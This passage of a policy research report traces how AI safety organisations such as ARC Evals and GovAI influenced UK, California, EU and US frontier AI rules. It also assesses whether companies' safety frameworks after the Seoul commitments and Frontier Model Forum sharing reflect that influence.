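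The advisory board is weaker evidence than the hiring. Its seven initial members included Christiano and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, but three came from national security: the deputy national security adviser, the chief scientific adviser for national security and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Similarly, Christiano reviewed the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, alongside Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who is sceptical of many catastrophic scenarios. According to the paper, the reviewers only provided comments, and it does not represent their views.

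### California, from SB 294 to SB 53

California is the clearest case of direct consultation. *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, an announcement from Senator Scott Wiener's office, says that ARC helped develop SB 294, a September 2023 bill. The bill would have required companies to disclose which risks they tested for, how they would respond to warning signs, and when they would consider it dangerous to add unpredictable new capabilities. These requirements closely resemble the components that ARC Evals published later that month. In the same announcement, Christiano supported requiring companies to have "clear policies for looking for early warning signs of dangerous capabilities".

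SB 294 was a statement of intent that could not become law in that form, and its successors had other influences. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024 to set safety standards for developers of the largest models, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*. KQED's *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills* reports that Wiener said the bill drew heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and set up a working group to propose an alternative. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, led the group.

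SB 53, the 2025 law that followed, keeps the threshold idea. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework describing its thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk and the mitigations it will apply after testing. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving, for example, a biological weapon or a loss of control.

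The same committee analysis lists Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as sponsors. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that promotes a bill and often helps develop it. Sponsorship is therefore better evidence of involvement than a supportive quotation, but it does not show who wrote the threshold clause. Encode Justice also campaigns on other AI issues, and Economic Security California Action works mainly on economic policy, so the coalition of sponsors extended beyond the safety community.

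To meet objections, lawmakers also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Unlike ARC Evals' proposal, SB 53 does not require a company to say when it would stop development. It requires the company to describe its approach but sets no particular standard for it.

*WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, describes SB 53 as turning companies' existing voluntary commitments into law. The threshold idea could therefore have reached the final bill through Anthropic's example, Seoul or the governor's working group, even if nobody at ARC had spoken to Wiener. The evidence supports a community role in the origin and early wording of SB 294. For SB 53, it supports a community role in earlier timing and active sponsorship, but it is still unclear who wrote individual clauses.

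### The EU code's safety chapter

The European Union came to the same idea later, through a law already in progress. The European Parliament added rules for general-purpose AI to the AI Act in June 2023. Negotiators then focused on models that might pose a "systemic risk", initially defined as those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Ritchie and colleagues attribute this change to a concern that a few very large models could have a disproportionate effect on the market. The Act came into force in August 2024, with the details left to a code of practice.

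The community's role in drafting is much clearer here. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the work. Those responsible for the safety chapter included Rajkumar, formerly the British department's only frontier AI researcher, and Markus Anderljung of GovAI, who co-wrote the British policy history. Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards. But the experts also included Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, and Matthias Samwald, who studies AI in medicine. The experts revised several drafts after comments from companies, academics and campaign groups.

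The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) says that appropriate measures will often mean adopting at least the "state of the art". A company can use a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out systemic risk that way. Leading companies' practices can therefore become requirements for other companies. If Anthropic develops a better test, for example, others may have to match it. The clause may not have come from the safety community, though, because European law often refers to the state of the art.

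GovAI also claims some influence on the Act itself. It says that participants in the final negotiations referred to its report on releasing powerful models openly, and that its survey of expert opinion on safety practices circulated among policymakers in the EU and UK. GovAI is reporting its own influence here, and a reference to its report does not show that the report changed anyone's mind. The EU record is therefore evidence that the community directly helped word the code, but not that the law behind it originated in the community.

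### The US institute

Most of the evidence that the safety community influenced the United States government concerns whom the government appointed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most advanced models to report training runs and safety tests, but not to set capability thresholds or stop when a model crossed one. The new US AI Safety Institute opened under Elizabeth Kelly, previously an economic adviser at the White House. In April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit, the Commerce Department announced Christiano as the institute's head of AI safety.

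Safety-community ideas also seem to have appeared earlier, in the commitments that AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. The companies promised to test whether models could copy themselves. ARC Evals was already studying this danger and had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic for "autonomous replication and adaptation" before their release. The timing and subject suggest that the community helped put this test on the list, but they do not show who proposed it. GovAI joined a large consortium supporting the US institute in January 2024, but its membership does not show that it influenced the institute.

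Christiano helped design the threshold idea, advised the British taskforce, took part in consultations on the first California bill and then worked for the US institute. This is strong evidence of access, but these roles are connected through one person's career, so they should not count as independent confirmations that the community shaped policy in three governments.

### Other reasons for governments to act

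Governments had good reasons to become interested in AI even without the safety community. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had 100 million monthly users by early 2023. Donelan called its release "a breakthrough moment for humanity". Millions of voters had now used a powerful AI system, so politicians would have needed something to say about it anyway.

But ChatGPT alone does not explain the direction of British policy. In March 2023, four months after its release, the government still said that new rules for such models would be "premature". The government's £100 million taskforce was originally meant to support national AI capabilities and adoption as well as safety. By June, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced the summit and refocused the taskforce on safety. The letter calling for a pause and a Center for AI Safety statement comparing AI risk with pandemics and nuclear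 war had both appeared in between.

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also met Sunak in May and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. This supports the view that companies influenced the government, but it does not separate their influence from the safety community's, since these are the three developers with strong ties to that community. They also had commercial reasons to help shape any rules governments might adopt.

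The UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit might well have happened without the safety community, although perhaps later and with a different agenda. A House of Lords committee had proposed in 2018 that London host a global summit on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019. Sunak wanted economic growth and said he hoped to make the UK the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation". The UK could not match American or Chinese spending on AI, but it could still gain influence by bringing other countries together.

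National-security agencies had an obvious interest in whether AI models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, whether or not the agencies worried about a rogue superintelligence. Their representatives held three of the taskforce advisory board's seven seats, more than any other group. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

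These explanations account better for why governments were interested than for what they adopted. The UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) shows that by early September the government wanted the summit to identify "appropriate measures which individual organisations should take". The government needed specific measures, and ARC Evals had a detailed proposal. GovAI also describes governments in 2023 as under pressure to act but unsure what to do, though its business is policy advice and this account makes its work look more important.

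Without ARC Evals, officials might have borrowed something similar from nuclear power or aviation, where regulators have long set limits on acceptable risk. The case that the community influenced the policy's particular form and its arrival within months in 2023 is therefore stronger than the case that it caused governments to act at all. In the earlier calculation, some of the resulting change in company practice counts as part of the untreated trend, even if the policy's wording came from the community.

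Events in 2025 strengthen the case that governments act on their own motives. Britain renamed its AI safety institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Rachovitsa argues in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that both now focus only on security risks. The US standards agency told its scientific partners to remove "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them. The US also did not take part in the second and third joint tests by the international network of safety institutes.

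The change kept part of the community's agenda, since tests for biological weapons and cyberattacks fit a security mission. If governments kept those tests for their own reasons, they might have developed some of them without the community. But both countries had changed governments since 2023, so the new governments' priorities in 2025 are an imperfect guide to what Sunak and Biden would have done without the community's advice.

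## How summits, safety institutes and laws reached developers

When governments borrow an idea from the AI safety community, it contaminates the control group only once it reaches developers. A developer is exposed when a government asks something of it through a summit, institute or law, and it responds if it then does something it would not otherwise have done. A company that signs a pledge and ignores it has been exposed but has not responded. Exposure is fairly easy to document because governments publish lists of signatories. Response is harder to document, since a company that publishes a framework after a summit might have published it anyway.

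### What the Seoul commitments asked for

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They included Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the three developers with strong ties to the AI safety community. The other thirteen had weaker ties: Amazon, Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). However, Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon in Anthropic.

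AGORA's copy of the text groups the promises under three outcomes. The first is that companies identify, assess and manage risks, including through the thresholds and stopping rule described earlier. They must assess a model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The second is accountability inside the company, with named roles and enough resources to carry out the plan. The third is transparency, which requires companies to tell the public how they are implementing the commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit. Companies must also explain what part outsiders play in assessing their models.

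The companies promised to demonstrate all this by publishing a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. They faced no penalty for missing the deadline. The commitments covered only "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a signatory with no such model could argue that it had little to publish.

Three days before the Paris summit, the British government added NVIDIA, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI to the list, bringing it to twenty signatories (MLex, 2025). A separate business pledge at Seoul included South Korean companies that had not signed the main commitments, among them Kakao, SK Telecom, KT and LG AI Research. According to Asia Business Daily's *Commitment to Responsible AI Development*, the pledge covered cooperation with safety institutes and ways of identifying AI-generated content.

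### What the signatories published

Several of the weakly tied companies published close to the deadline. Meta released its framework in the week before the summit, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs the same month, and xAI dated its draft 10 February, the day the summit opened. By March, METR (2025) listed twelve company frameworks, including those of Cohere, G42, Naver and NVIDIA.

The table compares the eight weakly tied companies on three elements that METR looked for in December 2025.

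| Developer | Framework published | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Week before the Paris summit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, final version in August | Yes | Yes | No |
| G42 | By March 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
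| Naver | By March 2025 | No | Yes | No |
| NVIDIA | By March 2025 | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | By March 2025 | No | No | No |

Only Meta, Microsoft and G42 have all three. The Seoul text allows companies to define thresholds by something other than capabilities, so a "No" in the first of these columns does not prove a breach. A "No" in the last column is harder to excuse, because the Seoul stopping rule covers development as well as deployment.

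The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original sixteen companies shortly after the deadline. It found that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had failed to fulfil at least one part of the commitment. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, summarises the group's results as six companies fully complying, four partly complying and six falling short.

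METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had still published nothing ten months after the deadline: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR does not count either as a framework for severe risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) likewise counts eight of the twenty signatories as having broken the promise to publish. Of the thirteen weakly tied companies that signed in May 2024, seven published a framework and six did not.

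Publishing a framework is also different from following it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company adheres to its own framework. G42 and Anthropic had both promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance, which most of the industry had not. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) rates xAI's framework as substantially implemented, based on the company's own survey answer. The institute could not establish how far Meta had implemented its framework. Amazon gives a little more detail in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a submission to an international reporting scheme, where it states that it tests its Nova models against the thresholds in its framework.

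Companies do not promise much in these documents. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The criteria are demanding for such a young field, and the scores reflect what companies wrote, not what they did. But the study also found phrases such as "may consider" attached to important decisions, including whether to pause development, and a company can satisfy such wording without changing its plans.

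### Did companies sign only what they already planned?

A sceptic could accept all these dates and still deny that the Seoul summit changed anything. Companies like to make promises they already intend to keep, especially when two governments will publicise them. If Microsoft and Amazon were going to write frameworks in early 2025 anyway, the summit only gave them a convenient occasion to promise them.

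There is some support for this. Amazon said when it endorsed the commitments that they "in many ways represent the culmination of a multi-year effort", according to AWSInsider (2024). Microsoft and Amazon had both described relevant practices before Seoul. AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023) records that Microsoft was already testing models by attacking them and had a joint board with OpenAI to review frontier models before release. AGORA's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) shows that Amazon described model evaluations and risk assessments in the same month. The strongly tied developers had little new to write, since the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* calls for developers to publish frameworks "unless they have already done so".

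But Microsoft and Amazon wrote the 2023 documents for the Bletchley summit, after the British technology secretary asked companies to publish their safety policies. The documents therefore show what the companies did before Seoul, but not what they would have done if no government had asked.

They also lacked what Seoul added. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, an Effective Altruism Forum post from the week of the announcement, describes only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as having anything like a responsible scaling policy. The post expresses doubt that the other companies would write good ones, because most of them had no staff working on tests for dangerous capabilities. Yet seven of those companies produced a framework within a year.

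The companies' own explanations are even better evidence. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) says that it "has its genesis in" the Seoul commitments, which is hard to reconcile with the view that Microsoft had planned the framework independently. The company had some reason to flatter the governments involved, but it could have done that without giving up credit for the idea. The framework also goes beyond earlier practice. It sets out a first round of general tests for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Models that do well on these tests get a deeper assessment covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy.

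ConductAtlas' *Meta Frontier AI Framework* quotes Meta describing its framework as "in line with the commitment we made" at Seoul. Meta could have written that even if it had planned the framework before the summit. But Meta had campaigned for releasing powerful models openly, and in the framework it concedes that some may be too dangerous to release. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta’s Frontier AI Framework* (2025) points out that Meta did not publish the framework "entirely at their discretion", because it had already promised to do so. The centre was an advocacy group that wanted stricter rules, but it is right that the promise came first.

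Amazon links its framework to its endorsement of the commitments and also thanks METR for feedback on drafts. The summit may therefore have passed on a demand that began in the safety community and also given a company with weak ties to that community a reason to consult one of its organisations directly. If so, Amazon's ties in 2025 were partly a result of its exposure in 2024, and a researcher who sorted companies by their 2025 ties would be sorting them partly by their response to the treatment.

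xAI's draft looks least like a plan that was already under way. xAI (2025) applied it only to future models "not currently in development" and left its thresholds as placeholders. For a test of practical virology, for example, the threshold was "X% (e.g. 15%)", when the best models were already scoring 35.4%. xAI promised an updated version within three months. It missed that deadline too, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported, and xAI published a finished framework only in August. A company that had been preparing such a document for its own reasons would probably have had some numbers ready. The draft's date and its gaps suggest that the summit determined when xAI published, though not which tests it chose. Several of those, including the WMDP questions on hazardous knowledge, came from the Center for AI Safety, whose director has advised xAI.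 That is a direct tie, and another reason to doubt that xAI belongs in a control group.

The sceptic has a better case for other signatories. Magic published its policy in 2024, months before it signed. NVIDIA signed three days before the deadline and published a framework by March, so it had probably started work before signing. The eight companies that signed and did not publish are hard to explain if companies signed only what they already planned to do. Some of them may have had no frontier model to write about, but others presumably found the promise easy to make and easy to ignore.

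The companies that complied may simply be the ones that would have written frameworks anyway. Comparing them with companies that never signed would help, but every company on METR's list of twelve is a signatory. This could be because signing had a strong effect, or because the companies most inclined to publish were the ones willing to sign. For Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI, the dates and Microsoft's account favour the first explanation, at least for whether and when they wrote their frameworks. There is much less evidence that the Seoul summit changed how thoroughly any of them tested a model.

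The earlier calculation used Meta's and xAI's frameworks to estimate the untreated trend. If both companies published because of Seoul, their frameworks are not evidence of how many companies would have published without the summits.

### What testing by governments adds

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to test their own models. Government institutes also offered to test them, and the US AI Safety Institute began with developers that had strong ties to the AI safety community. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with it in August 2024, and by the end of that year the American and British institutes had jointly tested models from both companies before release.

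Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026 with the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk reported that CAISI had by then renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Microsoft has also worked with government institutes on evaluation methods, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report*.

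NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers give CAISI access to models before public release, often with safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can also measure capabilities the safeguards would block. Experts from across the government can take part, and some of the testing can happen in classified settings. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models.

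Classified testing is the clearest example of what governments can add to a company's own testing. In its December 2025 framework, xAI concludes that its models pose an acceptable nuclear risk, partly because it is reasonably confident that they have not learned sensitive, non-public nuclear information. But a company without access to secret weapons research has no good way to recognise such information in a model's answers. A government evaluator with the right clearance can compare the answers with what weapons scientists know.

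A government tester can also give several companies' models the same tasks, which makes the results easier to compare than results from tests each company designed for itself. It has no product to launch, but it may have other interests. CAISI, for example, describes part of its purpose as understanding the state of international AI competition, which is a different goal from preventing catastrophe.

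The agreements give CAISI no power to block a release. NIST writes of "voluntary product improvements", but its announcement does not identify which companies' models CAISI evaluated or what those companies changed in response. xAI and Microsoft are exposed to government testing, but their response is unknown. An institute might even lead a company to do less of its own testing, if managers decide that the government is now handling it.

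### California's law

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers above its revenue and computing thresholds to publish a framework, whether or not they signed commitments at Seoul. They must also follow that framework, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

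Some duties concern models that the public never sees. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) adds that large developers must review their frameworks every year and keep a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously.

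The main change from Seoul is that large developers can now be fined up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows exactly what would count as a violation. The rule also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to break than a precise one.

xAI's response to this law is easier to identify than any company's response to Seoul. It updated its framework on 30 December 2025, two days before the law took effect, and stated that the new version complied with it. It renamed the document a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework", close to the law's own term. The February draft had focused on events that could cause more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage. The December version adopts California's definition, with its lower threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries.

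The tests changed much less. Four of the five benchmarks for malicious use in xAI's February draft remain in the December version. The draft gave "less than 50%" as an example of a possible threshold for how often a model lies under pressure on one benchmark, and the December version adopts that figure as its limit. For biology and chemistry, however, xAI replaced the draft's placeholder scores, which measured what the model knows, with a test of whether it refuses. The model must answer restricted questions less than one time in 20. Some of these changes may date from the August version, when SB 53 was still a bill.

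SB 53 also complicates the comparison of grades because it took effect between the two editions of the *AI Safety Index*. xAI accepts that the law applies to it, and Meta easily meets its revenue threshold and very probably its computing threshold. Part of the improvement in these two companies' grades may therefore have come from the law requiring them to disclose work they were already doing. Microsoft also issued a revised framework in February 2026, but the timing alone does not show that the California law prompted it.

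Other governments may extend or weaken these duties. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. Also in December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. SB 53 allows California to accept federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as its own. As of July 2026, SB 53's main duties remained in force, according to the National Law Review.

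### The EU's code

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a sufficiently powerful general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The duties for these models began on 2 August 2025. The Act lets the European Commission enforce them from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

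Signing the code of practice is one way to demonstrate compliance. The code's safety chapter asks each signatory to divide systemic risks into measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond the model's current abilities, so the company has to decide in advance how it will respond to a more dangerous model.

Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere and IBM signed the code, as did the three strongly tied developers. xAI signed only the safety chapter, the one relevant here. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. Meta is still exposed, because the Act applies to it and it must show by other means that it complies.

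Outsiders cannot see everything that companies do in response to the code. Signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, but they need not publish them in full. The *AI Safety Index* can therefore list Mistral as a company without a published framework even though Mistral must submit one to the AI Office. An index based on public documents would miss any testing that Mistral does for the regulator, and so would overstate the gap between Mistral and the strongly tied developers.

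The code has also brought companies back to the safety community for help. Within two weeks of the duties taking effect, METR had updated its *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template that developers could adapt. The template draws mainly on the code's safety chapter and, to a lesser extent, on METR's own comparison of company frameworks. A developer that used it would be using METR's wording to follow European law.

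### Exposure by date

The next table lists the instruments in order. Its third column includes only weakly tied developers, to show when each instrument reached the supposed control group.

| Date | Instrument | Weakly tied developers newly exposed | Observed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Amazon, Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu AI | Seven published a framework and six did not |
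| August 2024 | First US testing agreements | None (OpenAI and Anthropic signed) | None expected |
| February 2025 | Seoul commitments, later signatories | NVIDIA, Magic, MiniMax, 01.AI | NVIDIA and Magic have frameworks; the other two had published nothing by December 2025 |
| August 2025 | EU AI Act duties and code of practice | Developers offering the most powerful models in the EU, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI | Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral signed; xAI signed the safety chapter; Meta refused |
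| January 2026 | SB 53 | Large developers above the computing threshold, including xAI and very probably Meta | xAI rewrote its framework around the law; Meta's response is unclear |
| May 2026 | Further US testing agreements | Microsoft and xAI | Both agreed to tests before release; any changes to their models are not public |

Researchers have little chance to use companies that the Seoul summit had not yet reached as controls. The summit reached thirteen companies with weak ties to the AI safety community on the same day, including four of the six in the *AI Safety Index*, and the four companies that joined later did so only days before the deadline.

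The American testing agreements look more promising as a source of a control group, but the date a company signed is a poor guide to when its exposure began. For about 20 months, OpenAI and Anthropic had formal agreements while Microsoft and xAI did not, so a researcher might use Microsoft and xAI to estimate how government testing affected OpenAI and Anthropic. But xAI was already drawing on the government's advice about dangerous capabilities at least four months before it agreed to government tests. In its December 2025 framework, xAI lists the steps towards a biological or chemical weapon at which its models should withhold help, and it credits specialists at several organisations, including CAISI's parent agency, NIST, with helping to identify those steps.

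## The Frontier Model Forum and enterprise customers

Safety practices can also spread between AI companies without any government asking for them. Some spread through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association where developers with both strong and weak ties to the AI safety community work together on testing. Business customers might also spread them by asking every supplier for tests that one supplier already runs. The Forum publishes much about its work, but there is little public evidence on whether customers do this.

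### Members and admission rules

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. AIwire's *Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic Form Coalition for Responsible AI* (2023) reported that all four had been among the seven companies that met President Biden the week before to discuss voluntary safeguards. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, according to the dated list in the Forum's *Publications*. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director told Congress in June 2026 that it still had the same six members, half of which are strongly tied developers and half weakly tied.

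Amazon and Meta joined the Forum the day before the Seoul commitments came out, which makes the Forum's influence hard to isolate. Both companies later linked their safety frameworks to the commitments, but the Forum may also have helped. Comparing dates can't separate two influences that began a day apart.

The Frontier Model Forum's admission rules are another possible influence. According to its *Membership* page, a company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and that it supports evaluations by outsiders. It must also fund the Forum for at least three years.

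A company that wants to join therefore has a reason to adopt these practices first, which would be a spillover if the practices came from the safety community. But the same rules favour companies that already followed the practices, so members would test more than non-members even if the Forum had influenced no one. The rules also may not be very demanding. If they were the same when Meta joined in May 2024, Meta satisfied them nine months before it had a safety framework.

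### What the members share

By the end of July 2026, the Forum had published 18 short briefs and five longer technical reports. The first, in October 2023, explained red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses. A brief on the components of safety frameworks followed in November 2024, and one on thresholds came out three days before the Paris summit. The technical reports cover topics such as assessing dangerous capabilities and using outside assessors.

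The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* for 2024–2025 credits the Forum with "a key role in pioneering" these frameworks. The dates support a smaller claim, because METR and Anthropic had published the idea more than a year before the Forum's first brief on it. The Forum could still have helped Amazon and Meta work out what to write, and because its briefs are public, it could have helped Mistral and xAI too.

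The Forum also pays for tests through the AI Safety Fund, which it manages. Its four founding companies set up the fund with several philanthropic donors, including Jaan Tallinn, a long-standing funder of AI safety work. One grant went to SecureBio for the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions, with photographs and microscope images, about troubleshooting laboratory work on viruses. SecureBio makes the test available to company safety teams, regulators and academics. xAI has never belonged to the Forum, but its 2025 draft framework included a placeholder threshold for this test. So a weakly tied developer planned to use a test that the strongly tied developers and a community funder had helped to pay for.

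Since March 2025, members have also had a private channel. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three kinds of information that members may exchange: vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to give answers that its safeguards should block); threats, such as attempts to steal a model; and what they learn about "capabilities of concern", including help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

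The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, adds that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. It does not disclose which company shared what, so outsiders cannot tell whether Meta now runs a test that Anthropic wrote.

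Researchers could in principle compare Meta, which the agreement covered, with xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers, which it did not. But there is no good measurement from before the agreement began, and the earlier *AI Safety Index* grades date from a few months afterwards. Between the two editions, xAI's grade for risk assessment rose more than Meta's. This is weak evidence that the agreement made little difference, because California's new law affected both companies in the same period. The contrast may not last, since the Forum plans to try sharing information with frontier companies that are not members.

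### How one company's threshold could become a standard

A method from a developer with strong ties to the AI safety community could become an industry standard through the Forum. The developer writes a threshold for its own framework, and its staff bring it to one of the Forum's expert groups, such as the biosafety group, which has met every two months. The Forum then publishes a common version. Other companies can adopt this version as the industry's view, which is easier than telling customers and shareholders that they copied a competitor. European regulators might also treat it as evidence of the "state of the art" that the EU's code of practice often asks companies to match.

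The biosafety thresholds are the best test of this account. In May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* reported an "emerging consensus" on when a model needs further assessment or stronger safeguards. The shared threshold concerns "uplift", the help a model gives someone beyond what they could get elsewhere. A model crosses the threshold if it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. The brief reproduces the members' own thresholds, most of which also cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

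| Developer | Ties | Who receives the help | How much help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Strong | People with basic scientific or technical training | "Significantly assist" | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Strong | An actor with few resources | "Significantly assist" | Not specified |
| OpenAI | Strong | Novices with a basic relevant background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools available in 2021 |
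| Amazon | Weak | People who are not experts in the subject | "Material uplift" | Other public research or tools |
| Meta | Weak | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Enough to complete complex laboratory work | Other public research or tools |
| Microsoft | Weak | A low-skilled actor, at its highest risk level | "Significantly lowers the barriers" | Not specified |

The Forum's version is closest to Anthropic's. Anthropic's October 2024 policy refers to "individuals or groups" and to "obtaining, producing, or deploying" weapons. Both expressions reappear in the Forum's definition with small changes, and none of the other five companies used either one. Whoever drafted the brief probably worked from Anthropic's policy. This is fairly good evidence that the language of a developer with strong ties to the AI safety community became the common version.

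There is much less evidence that the common version changed what anyone else did. All six companies had published their thresholds before the brief came out, so it cannot have caused them, although earlier meetings might have. Microsoft and OpenAI both describe an expert developing a "highly dangerous novel threat", but they already had a joint safety board and did not need the Forum to exchange ideas. The brief also cites work by biosecurity researchers from 2023 and 2024 on the same danger, and companies that consult the same specialists could arrive at similar thresholds without copying one another. Dated drafts from Amazon or Meta would help settle this, if the companies released them.

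The consensus is also weaker than it appears. The companies do not agree on what counts as "significant" help, and the Forum acknowledges that each developer must use its own judgement. The companies also measure help against different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with what was available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, while Amazon compares it with whatever is publicly available now. As public tools improve, a new model could cross OpenAI's threshold and stay below Amazon's. Meta and Anthropic may therefore use the same terms but run quite different tests.

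Some of the Forum's work comes from outside the safety community. In November 2026 it released a method for rating how serious a cyber jailbreak is, which Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compared to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams have long used for software flaws. In the Forum's announcement, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, an Amazon security executive welcomed the method and noted that Amazon had contributed to it. Amazon has only weak ties to the safety community, and the idea behind the method came from ordinary cybersecurity. If Anthropic adopts the method, that should not count as the safety community's influence.

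### Scores on the White House commitments

One study directly compares members with non-members, looking at the voluntary promises companies made to the Biden White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The promises included red-teaming their models, sharing information about risks, and publishing the results of safety evaluations.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They gave a company a point only if its own public documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on about three-quarters of them, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

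Every Forum member scored higher than every non-member. The six members averaged 74.4% and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%, based on the study's full table of indicators. The study's text gives 39.0% for the non-members and lists lower scores for Palantir and Scale AI than the table does. The gap between members and non-members is about 34 points using the table's figures and 35 using the text's.

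Dividing the members by their ties to the safety community gives a more detailed picture.

| Group | Average score | Reported safety evaluations | Red-teaming covered every listed risk | Joined a forum for sharing standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
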